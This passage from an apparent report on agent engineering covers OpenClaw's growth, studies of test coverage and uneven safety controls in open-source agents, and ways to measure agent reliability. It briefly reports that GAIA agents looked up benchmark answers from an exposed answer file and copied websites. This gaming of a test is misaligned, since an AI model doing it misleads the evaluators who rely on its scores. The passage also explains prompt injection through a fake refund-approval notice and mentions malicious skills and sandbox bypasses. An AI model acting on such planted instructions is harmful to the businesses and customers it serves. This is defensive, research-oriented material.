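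Customers also need a version of this record. Anthropic announced only one of the three changes, the lower effort setting, in its release notes. The notes for 26 March mention a new message encouraging users to clear old sessions, but not that the harness would start removing reasoning from them. The notes for 10 April list dozens of fixes, including one to the spacing of a login link, but not the fix for the caching fault. The notes for 16 April do not mention the length limits.

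This matters most to companies that follow Kellogg's advice and build on a general agent. A firm whose product used the Agent SDK could have seen its agent get worse in April without changing anything, and it could not have learned why from the release notes. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ, writing about a separate complaint, points out that a person working with Claude Code notices poor output and corrects it, but in an automated process the mistake may not surface until three tasks later.

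## OpenClaw and nine other open-source agents: what their tests cover

Outsiders can check how much of an open-source agent's harness its tests cover, because the developers publish the tests along with the code, but they can't do this for Claude Code. OpenClaw, the most popular of these open-source agents, is also the clearest example of how quickly one person can assemble an agent.

### From a weekend project to 80,000 changes

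OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat programs such as WhatsApp and Slack. If a user's brother asks which iPad the user bought for their father, the user can tell OpenClaw to find the receipt and answer him. To do this, the agent needs access to the user's email and permission to send messages in the user's name.

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote the first version of OpenClaw, then called WhatsApp Relay, as a weekend project in November 2025. Two months later, after several name changes, he announced the name OpenClaw and reported two million visitors in one week. The project also had more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow. Steinberger wrote that it had already grown "far beyond what I could maintain alone". In mid-February, Willison (2026)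 counted 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. Steinberger joined OpenAI that month and announced that a foundation would take over the project. By 26 August, OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are files of instructions for particular jobs, and share them through a public registry, ClawHub. At first, nobody had to review a skill before it appeared there. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports that in February a security company found that 341 of 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious.

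The registry kept growing anyway, from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, according to Xiong and Zhang's *After the Party* (2026). Of the June skills, 78% had neither a star nor a comment. ClawHub displays results from three automated scanners, but these disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. After having two people judge a sample of 180 skills, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the best scanner flagged 61% of the skills a person would want reviewed, and the worst flagged 22%. A skill may contain only written instructions for an agent and no code, so a scanner that looks for harmful code can miss the danger.

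OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day, according to Steinberger's count on the OpenClaw blog. The maintainers closed 746 as invalid, including some that described normal behaviour, such as the agent's ability to run commands, as a flaw. But they published 535 as security advisories, and they fixed faults that included ways around the sandbox and mistakes in the approval process. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 published advisories by mid-May.

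The maintainers also had to deal with code written by other people's agents. Xiong and Zhang found that the project received 16,859 pull requests (proposed code changes) in March alone. Some contributors ran automated systems that opened hundreds. Steinberger told GitHub that he calls pull requests "prompt requests". He doesn't mind whether a person or an agent wrote the code, but he wants evidence that the contributor thought about the feature, such as a transcript of the conversation with the agent or a screenshot of the result.

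Steinberger used to release new versions alone, but a second person now works on releases with him, and each release follows a script and needs a sign-off. Tests of the whole program now run automatically on every pull request; previously, someone had to run them on a laptop. The team also added monitoring, wrote down which behaviour counts as a security fault, and moved functions out of the core program into plugins.

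These are ordinary practices at software companies, and OpenClaw adopted many of them only after millions of people had visited its website. Even with these practices, the project went nearly seven weeks without a release, after making 106 in the previous 230 days. The OpenClaw post announcing version 2.0 on 30 August explains that the work had outgrown both the program's foundations and its release process. The new version contained more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of all the project had ever accepted.

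Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that developers can fix vulnerabilities but can't easily remove the risk of an agent acting on its own, because that ability attracts users. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained about tighter restrictions on which files the agent could reach. TechSpot noted that version 2.0 still leaves sandboxing off by default.

OpenClaw therefore supports the claim about speed only for its first version.

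### How large OpenClaw is

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives two different figures for the size of OpenClaw's code. (The lead author is not the Xiong who wrote *After the Party*.) The introduction cites the project's website for a figure of 196,000 lines, while the table of tested agents gives 851,000 for a release from late March. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

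The larger figure is for the version they tested, so it is the better one to use with their results. The smaller one, 196,000, may be a mistake, since it is also the number of stars Willison reported in mid-February.

Other counts of OpenClaw's code vary, but by all of them the weekend project had become too large for one person to read. The developer of a smaller rival told VentureBeat that he found nearly 400,000 lines when he first examined OpenClaw, and thought this too much to review properly. OSS Insight gives more than 270,000 for the parts comparable to another rival. Barbaste and colleagues put the July version at roughly 500,000 or more, and warn that such figures depend on the counting method. A count can include or leave out tests, plugins and the phone and desktop programs.

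### What coverage and mutation scores measure

Xiong and colleagues studied the tests of OpenClaw and nine other agents. They chose agents with at least 10,000 stars, a recent release and tests they could run themselves. They were especially interested in LLM-dependent harness code, whose behaviour depends on the model's output.

A simplified version of the refund agent's code shows which lines count:

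```
def handle(reply, order):
    limit = load_refund_limit()
    if reply.tool == "refund":
        if order.price > limit:
            return ask_staff(order)
        return pay_back(order)
    return send(reply.text)
```

The line that loads the refund limit does the same thing whatever the model outputs. The next line reads the model's reply, so it depends on the model directly. The lines that check the price and pay the customer don't read the reply, but they also depend on the model because they run only if it outputs a refund request. In this example, five of the six lines in the function are LLM-dependent.

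The researchers wrote a program that finds such lines. It starts wherever an agent calls a model and follows the model's output through the rest of the code.

They then measured the tests in three ways:

- **Line coverage** is the share of lines that run during the tests. Suppose the limit is $100 and the only test refunds a $40 lamp. Three of the five LLM-dependent lines run: the two checks and the payment. Line coverage is 60%.
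- **Branch coverage** is the share of possible outcomes that the tests reach at each decision. The function has two decisions with two outcomes each. The lamp test reaches one outcome of each decision, so branch coverage is 50%.
- **Mutation score** is the share of deliberately introduced faults that the tests detect. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" in the price check, and runs the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests have missed the fault.

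Adding a second test with a $150 order would raise both coverage figures, but neither test would catch the altered price check, because the original and altered checks give different results only for an order of exactly $100. A team can also reach 100% coverage with tests that never check the results. The mutation score exposes such tests, as Böckeler found with the dashboard.

### Ten agents, from 5% to 93%

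The table gives the results for LLM-dependent code, in order of line coverage:

| Agent | Main use | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Writing code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Writing code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General assistance | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Fixing reported software problems | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | Writing code | 54% | 49% | 35% |
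| SWE-agent | Fixing reported software problems | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | Operating a web browser | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | Reviewing code | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Researching a topic | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| **Average** | | **44%** | **41%** | **34%** |

On average, the tests missed about two-thirds of the introduced faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but the tests still passed.

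LLM-dependent code makes up 22% of the lines in these projects but 32% of the branches, because the harness has to check the requests in the model's output and select how to handle them. Developers therefore have good reason to test this code more thoroughly than the rest.

The tests mostly don't focus on LLM-dependent code, although they don't clearly neglect it either. In eight of the ten agents, line coverage is lower for LLM-dependent code than for the whole project. Average branch coverage is slightly higher, at 41% for LLM-dependent code and 37% for the whole project. The main result is that these projects leave much of their code untested, whether or not it depends on the model.

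The study has no conventional applications for comparison, so it can't show that agents are tested worse than other software. It also covers only popular projects with working tests, and including projects without tests would have lowered the averages.

### Why this code is hard to test

Developers usually test a harness by replacing the real model with a mock, which returns a reply written in advance. The test then gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run.

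One such reply is easy to write, but a model's output often passes through several parts of the harness, and each part requires data in a certain form, earlier events in the right order, and particular settings. Suppose the online shop wants to test what its agent does when the payment system fails and the model then outputs a request for a member of staff. The test has to supply a valid refund request, an error that the harness can match to it, a saved conversation that contains both, and then the request for a member of staff. If any of these is wrong, the test may stop before it reaches the code it is meant to check, or fail for a reason that could never occur in real use.

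Xiong and colleagues call these expectations agent-harness contracts. To see where the contracts cause trouble, they examined 700 randomly chosen decisions in the ten agents' LLM-dependent code. Tests reached every outcome for 26% of the decisions, some for 25%, and none for 50%.

Decisions with a short, fixed list of possibilities were the easiest to test. Tests reached every outcome in half the cases (15 of 30) for rules that allow or forbid an action. The share was 38% for code that handles tool requests, perhaps because each tool comes with a written description of valid requests. It was 14% for code that coordinates the agent's steps or its subagents, and 18% for code that recovers from errors. In both, what happens depends on everything the agent has done so far.

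This pattern is a problem for anyone relying on the tests, because an agent's recovery code probably matters most in the long, unusual runs that developers find hardest to recreate.

In Kimi Code, the Chinese company Moonshot AI dealt with much of the difficulty by writing reusable functions that produce correctly formed model replies, scripted models that return a sequence of replies, and small local servers that imitate outside services. Developers can combine these to test new situations. OpenClaw has many mocks too, but its developers mostly built them for individual tests, so anyone testing a new path may have to assemble the whole situation again.

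### Generating the missing tests

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a model to write tests for LLM-dependent code that existing tests miss. It runs the new tests, measures which code they reach, and repeats the process for any code still not reached.

Other test generators work in much the same way, but HarnessTester also helps the model follow the contracts in two ways. Its prompt instructs the model to keep data in the form the harness uses, build the history that a situation requires, and put mocks where the code will call them. The model can also look up definitions in the agent's code. For instance, if a function expects an action, the model can check which fields an action must have before creating one for a test.

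In two hours per project, the tool raised line coverage of LLM-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25. The gains were about half as large without the help with contracts. The tool barely raised OpenClaw's mutation score, by 0.39 points, as the tests caught only 185 more of the nearly 47,000 faults the researchers had introduced.

Deliberate faults may not resemble the mistakes that programmers make, so the researchers also collected 250 real bugs that developers had fixed in the ten agents. The tests that existed at the time had missed all of them. The researchers gave HarnessTester the location of each bug, but not a description or the fix. A generated test counted only if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one, and a person confirmed that it had found the right bug.

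| Method | Real bugs found, of 250 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 |
| HarnessTester without help on contracts | 15 | 5 |
| Best general-purpose tools, one for each programming language | 2 | 0 |

HarnessTester did far better than competing tools, which weren't designed for agents. But it still missed 207 of the 250 bugs when it was told where to look, so it couldn't replace a team's own tests.

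The last experiment tested up to a hundred functions chosen from the current version of each agent. HarnessTester found 122 bugs, of which 88 were new to the developers. The developers had confirmed 69 of those 88 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. Eleven of the others were in Roo Code, whose repository had closed to new reports. The search cost about $82 in model use.

One new bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets when it saves a record of its work. The code removed them from plain text and simple lists, but not from lists inside other lists. If the model put a secret into a table of values, for example, the harness would write it to disk unprotected. The developers fixed the bug by making the code search lists at every depth.

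A programmer could make this mistake in any application that saves records. It went unnoticed because catching it required a test that imitated a valid model action, placed a secret deep inside it, and then read the saved file. That test was harder to think of because the model could choose the values, but it was still an ordinary test that exposed a fault in ordinary code.

### Controls that cover one route and miss another

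Test coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run, so it cannot show that a safeguard is missing. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for missing safeguards in 157 open-source agents. They selected projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026 and read their code, settings, documentation and tests. For each project, they recorded how the agent could act, the controls on those actions, the kinds of tests, and when an action might do harm.

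Many projects do have controls. In 148 of the 157 projects, the agent can run commands on the computer. Of these, 93% have some form of approval or authorisation, and 70% have a sandbox or another way to isolate what the agent does. Protection for secrets is less common. Of the 155 projects that handle passwords or access keys, 64% have code to manage them safely or remove them from records.

The researchers' main concern is that a control may cover only one of the routes an agent can take to the same kind of action. In 152 projects, the agent has several such routes. For example, it might change a file with an editing tool, a typed command or a plugin. In the online shop, the harness might check the $100 limit when a customer asks for a refund in the chat window. But if a nightly program lets the agent process emailed complaints and calls the payment system directly, those refunds aren't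 checked against the limit. Each route can pass its own tests even though the shop has no reliable limit.

Dai and colleagues conclude that projects often apply controls unevenly across such routes. The figure of 152 counts projects where overlapping routes make this problem possible, not projects shown to have it, and the researchers didn't try to get around the controls. They also warn that a visible control may not work, and that a company may have protections outside the published code. The evidence is clearer for some individual projects. In hexstrike-ai, a request that needs no login can reach the computer's command line, and the researchers found no sandbox.

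They recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects rather than to one way of reaching it. For the shop, this means putting the refund limit in the payment function, which every route has to pass through. They also recommend tests that fail if somebody removes the control.

Few of the existing tests are of this kind:

| Type of test | Projects, of 157 |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests of the program's functions | 137 |
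| Tests of security or safety boundaries | 95 |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 |
| Tests with hostile instructions or similar attacks on the model | 8 |

The last row includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A customer of the shop could write a complaint that includes a fake notice from management approving all refunds. A conventional test can check that the limit still holds when the model acts on the notice.

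### A tester's reply

In *Turns Out Testing is Hard*, software tester Keith Klain (2026) calls the September study "novelty laundering", by which he means giving an old idea a fashionable name and presenting it as a discovery. The study uses terms such as "execution surfaces" and "mode-switch-to-privilege chains". Klain writes that testers already call all of this system testing, which means testing the complete program instead of its separate parts.

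Klain is right about most of the study's findings. A bank that checked withdrawals at the counter but not at the cash machine would have the same fault as the shop with two routes to a refund, even with no model involved. His explanations for the gaps are also ordinary. Developers may not know they need these tests, may not know how to write them, or may be too rushed to write them.

Dai and colleagues argue that many of the gaps are specific to agents because they involve models choosing tools or acting on untrusted text. Their best example is the hostile instruction. Testers have long fed programs malicious input, but they could usually say exactly which input the program must reject. An agent has to read a customer's complaint and act on part of it, so the harness can't reject all text that contains a request. Checking what the whole agent does next is still system testing, but testers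 also have to decide how many complaints to try and what to conclude if the agent resists 99 of them.

### What the spread between projects shows

Kimi Code's developers reached 93% with techniques that programmers already used for software that depends on outside services. The low scores elsewhere are therefore poor evidence that conventional tests don't work on agents. Many teams haven't written such tests. Differences in what the agents do may explain part of the spread, since Kimi Code is a single agent for writing code, while OpenClaw coordinates several agents and connects to more than 20 chat services. But Roo Code, which also coordinates several agents, had the second-highest score.

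This supports one part of the claim about discipline, that established practice can be applied to the harness, including the code that handles the model's replies. It gives weaker support to the other part, that such practice makes an agent reliable, because neither study recorded how often the agents failed in use. The number of bugs HarnessTester found also doesn't closely follow test coverage. It found five in Kimi Code and 23 in Browser Use, as their coverage would suggest, but only seven in GPT Researcher, whose tests cover 11% of the relevant lines. The samples are small, and the counts depend on which bugs the tool can find.

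Even with better coverage, these tests wouldn't show how the model will behave, because in almost all of them a programmer has written the model's reply. Such a test can confirm that the harness sends a $150 refund request to a member of staff, but not that the model will request a refund only when the customer deserves one. To find that out, developers have to run the whole agent on realistic tasks, and run each task more than once.

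## The same task run many times: measuring an agent's reliability

Suppose the online shop tries its refund agent once on each of 100 complaints, and the agent gets 90 right. The agent might always handle those 90 correctly and always fail on the other ten. Or it might have a 90% chance of success on any complaint, so if the shop ran the same 100 again, the agent would probably fail on a different set of about ten. The pass rate is 90% either way, but fixed failures are much easier to manage, because the shop can find what the ten complaints have in common and send that kind to staff.

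### From a pass rate to pass^k

To tell these two agents apart, developers have to repeat the same tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure based on such repeats in *τ-bench*, a benchmark from the customer-service company Sierra. In each task, the agent serves a customer of an online retailer or an airline. A second model plays the customer, following instructions that allow only one correct outcome. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. Afterwards, code compares the retailer's database with the correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the right figures. An agent can still pass after breaking a rule, for example by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm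 it.

The measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k separate attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds twice running with probability p × p, and k times running with probability p^k. At 90%, eight successes in a row have a probability of 0.9^8, or about 43%. For a whole benchmark, pass^k is the average of this figure over the tasks, so agents with the same pass rate can have very different scores:

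| How the agent does on individual tasks | Average pass rate | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten always fails | 90% | 90% |

Developers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, but this method overestimates on average. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 25% chance of two successes in a row, but squaring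 the success rate from two runs gives 37.5% on average. The pass^k estimate for any single task is rough and becomes useful only when averaged over many tasks.

Researchers who study code generation had long used a similar measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent with a 50% success rate has a pass@8 of 99.6%, but a pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, of 0.4%. Pass@k makes sense if a test suite can pick out the attempt that worked and discard the rest, but an agent helping a customer with a broken lamp gets only one attempt.

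OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was under 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the agent must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Agents built on newer models show the same mixture. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet the standard deviation of its overall quality score between runs was less than one point out of 100. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) also reports that success rates varied by only about one point when researchers repeated a whole benchmark. Lucky and unlucky runs mostly cancel out over many tasks, so a steady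 average is a poor guide to what any one customer will get. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time.

### Errors over many steps

A similar calculation applies within a single long task, and it explains Horthy's worry about long runs. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any mistake ruins the result, the agent succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

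The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, but a coding agent that breaks a test can read the failure and try again. Suppose the harness detects every mistake and gives the model one more attempt, again with a 95% chance of success. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so the 20-step job succeeds about 95% of the time. If the harness detects only half the mistakes, the job succeeds 59% of the time. With no detection, a better model that gets 97% of steps right completes the job 54% of the time. Simple checking code can therefore improve reliability as much as a better model does.

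The formula can also overestimate reliability. A wrong figure stays in the context and may mislead the model at later steps, and a second attempt doesn't bring back money the shop has already paid out. Developers get a better estimate by measuring how often the agent completes the whole task than by multiplying guessed success rates for each step.

### What the Princeton study measured

The most thorough attempt to separate reliability from average success comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures:

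| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, steps and cost | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Rephrased instructions, altered data formats, and tool faults injected with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | A request to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
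| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the results are | Another model's review of the record of each run |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline half of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

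GAIA also needed repairs because the harness had given agents access to a file containing the answers, and some agents had looked up answers on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both before the final version.

One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures out of five score 1, four successes score 0.36, and an even split would score 0. An earlier formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, until four readers pointed out the error. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for this measure before the correction. In the corrected table in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

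Most agents coped well with technical faults such as timeouts and malformed replies. They had more trouble when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing the meaning, keeping between 76% and 96% of their accuracy, depending on the model. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, so a test that requires a fixed sequence of tool calls will fail on some good runs.

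On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The safety scores are less certain than the others because they rely on the judgment of GPT-4o.

### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures. Across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent got 16.7% of tasks right and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate got 80.0% right and scored 0.85.

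An agent can score high for consistency by failing nearly every time. The agent that got 16.7% right scored 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, higher than another that got 62.2% right. As an agent goes from nearly always failing to sometimes succeeding, its consistency falls, and it rises again only once the agent succeeds most of the time. pass^k doesn't have this problem, since failures never raise it.

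Three pages from the tracker, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show where the gains came from:

| Model | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
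| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Haiku already scored close to the maximum for robustness, so later models had little room to improve. Most of the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is in predictability, which partly depends on accuracy. For example, an agent that always claimed to be certain would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

The comparison also depends on how improvement is measured. Rabanser and colleagues expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, so by their reasoning it is fair to measure progress by how much of the remaining shortfall a new model removes. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the share of failed tasks fell by 48% and the shortfall in reliability fell by about 40%. By this measure, reliability improved nearly as much as the success rate, though the result covers only one pair of models and 26 tasks.

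The researchers' case is stronger on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. GPT-5.5's consistency score was 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. The researchers suggest that an agent can go wrong in more ways on open-ended web tasks than in a customer-service system with a fixed set of tools.

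The tracker's newest models in late November 2026 were GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Smaller studies cover some later models, and not all of their results support Princeton's conclusion. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the root causes of faults, with three attempts at each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so the improvement was mostly in reliability. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, results varied on 18% of 50 repeated tasks with GPT-Sol and on 46% with Sonnet, so models on sale at the same time can differ greatly in consistency.

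On at least some tasks, models can therefore become more reliable as they improve, without special effort, but a team can't assume that its own task is one of them.

### How many runs a test needs

A conventional test of the shop's refund limit needs only one run, because a second run would give the same answer. The shop needs many runs to show that an agent rarely fails.

Suppose the shop wants to show that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. If the agent failed exactly 1% of the time, the probability of n runs without a failure would be 0.99^n. The shop wants this probability to be below 5%, so that an agent this bad would seldom pass. This takes at least 299 runs. After 299 straight successes, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

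An agent fails the test if it fails even one of the 299 runs. To allow one failure, the shop would have to plan for 473 runs. Even good agents would often fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would complete 299 runs without a mistake only 22% of the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think agents that work unsupervised in high-stakes settings need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before their unpredictability stops mattering. Showing a 99.9% rate with 95% confidence takes 2,995 straight successes, and showing 99.999% takes almost 300,000. They set a lower bar for assistants whose work a person checks, which can still be useful if they fail unpredictably one time in ten.

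The runs must also resemble the agent's real work. If the shop repeats the broken-lamp complaint 299 times, it learns only how the agent handles that complaint. It would do better to draw 299 complaints at random from its records.

Detecting a regression is harder still. Say a new version of the agent succeeds 77% of the time and the old one 80%. Anthropic's engineers eventually found a 3% drop in Claude Code, so this is a realistic size. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs for each version is roughly

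```
(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / (0.80 − 0.77)²
```

which comes to about 2,900. The two figures in the first bracket correspond to the significance level and the chance of detection, and the middle bracket measures how much individual results vary. Because the size of the drop enters as a square, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many runs.

In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents per run for the agent and the simulated customer together. At that price, the 299 runs would have cost around $180 and the comparison of two versions around $3,500. A large company can afford that for an important release, but hardly for every edit to a prompt.

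Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because tasks on which both succeed or both fail no longer add noise. If only the old version succeeds on 6% of the tasks and only the new version succeeds on 3%, about 780 tasks are enough, with one run of each version per task. The reduction is smaller when an agent's results vary from run to run. In the *AgentLens* example, the results of half the scenarios could have changed between two runs of the same agent.

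A paired comparison holds constant only what the tester controls. Toloka's *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 with the same tasks, tools, policies and settings. But Toloka, which sells evaluation services, ran the models at different times and says it couldn't rule out hidden changes in the provider's systems.

With too few runs, teams can easily choose the wrong agent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Codex with the Luna model solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three runs, while a rival agent ranged from 66% to 71%, so either could have come out ahead in a single run. *Business Arena* (2026), in which agents run businesses in a simulated marketplace, attributes 35% of the variation in scores to differences between runs of the same model.

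When a conventional test fails, an engineer changes the code and reruns that test. The same habit is misleading with an agent, because some failures are bad luck and will pass on a rerun even if the engineer changes nothing. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that repeat runs tended to do better than the original run on tasks recorded as failures and worse on tasks recorded as successes. An engineer who edits a prompt and reruns only the failed tasks will therefore usually see an improvement, and has to rerun the successful tasks too to find out whether it is real.

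A team estimating an agent's average success rate learns more from running many different tasks than from repeating a few tasks many times. To estimate pass^8, however, it needs at least eight runs of each task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three things that a single pass rate combines: variation between runs of the same task, differences between tasks, and the remaining uncertainty in the estimate.

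### Does randomness set agents apart?

LangChain argues for a separate discipline partly because agents' results are random. M. Touheed argues similarly in a SiliconANGLE guest column, *Agentic workloads break assumptions about software testing. Here's how to cope* (2026), and thinks the biggest change is that engineers can't reproduce a failure by rerunning the program.

Some of this randomness is deliberate. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Developers can often turn this off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The output should then be the same every time, but it often isn't.

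*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which it adds, so the same prompt can produce a different answer when the server is busier. The rounding differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which token ranks first, and all the later text builds on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that small rounding differences early in a model's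 reasoning can lead to different chains of thought and affect its accuracy.

The engineers at Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs before the change and only one after it. The change also slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42.

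At least for a model that a company runs itself, variation between identical runs is largely an engineering choice, and companies mostly choose speed over repeatability. An agent's behavior also depends on web pages, databases and the time of day, but a harness can record what each tool returned and replay it. An engineer who made the model's output repeatable and replayed the tool results could reproduce a failure exactly. If randomness were the only difference between agents and other software, engineers could remove it.

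### Repeatable is not the same as specified

Perfectly repeatable output would improve an agent's reliability scores without making it any better at handling refunds. The agent would either always succeed or always fail at a given task, so its outcome consistency would be 1 and its pass^8 would equal its ordinary pass rate. The shop still wouldn't know how the agent would respond if the next customer described a broken lamp in different words.

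With ordinary code, a few tests can support a conclusion about many inputs. The refund limit is a single comparison, so if it treats orders of $99, $100 and $101 correctly, an engineer who reads the code has good reason to trust it at $50. Nobody can read a model that way. It might approve a refund for "the lamp arrived broken" and refuse one for "the lamp came in two pieces". If its output were repeatable, it would make the same two decisions every time. The engineer could reproduce the refusal but couldn't point to a rule that caused it or predict which other wordings would also be refused.

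Princeton's rewording tests measure this problem directly, and they suggest it is shrinking on well-defined tasks. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on τ-bench when the researchers rephrased the instructions. That is encouraging for a refund agent, though the test covered only 26 tasks, with a few rewordings of each.

A model may not use the shop's written policy as a specification, even though it looks like one. When Yao and colleagues removed the retailer's policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate fell only from 61% to 57%. They infer that the agent had mostly been relying on common sense. When they removed the airline's more complicated policy, the rate fell from 33% to 11%. Newer models follow instructions much better, but an agent can still behave correctly for reasons unrelated to the rule its developers wrote.

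A developer can make an agent's output repeatable, but can't list its possible inputs or derive its behaviour from a rule. These limits are a better argument than randomness for treating agents as different from other software.

### Engineers have handled variable systems before

Defenders of the application view can answer that much conventional software has never been predictable in practice. In a system spread over many computers, messages arrive late, twice or in the wrong order, and a fault may appear once in a million requests. Engineers respond with timeouts, operations that are safe to repeat, detailed logs and targets such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. Manufacturers, who have dealt with variation for even longer, test samples from a production line, plot the results over time, and investigate when the defect rate moves outside its normal range.

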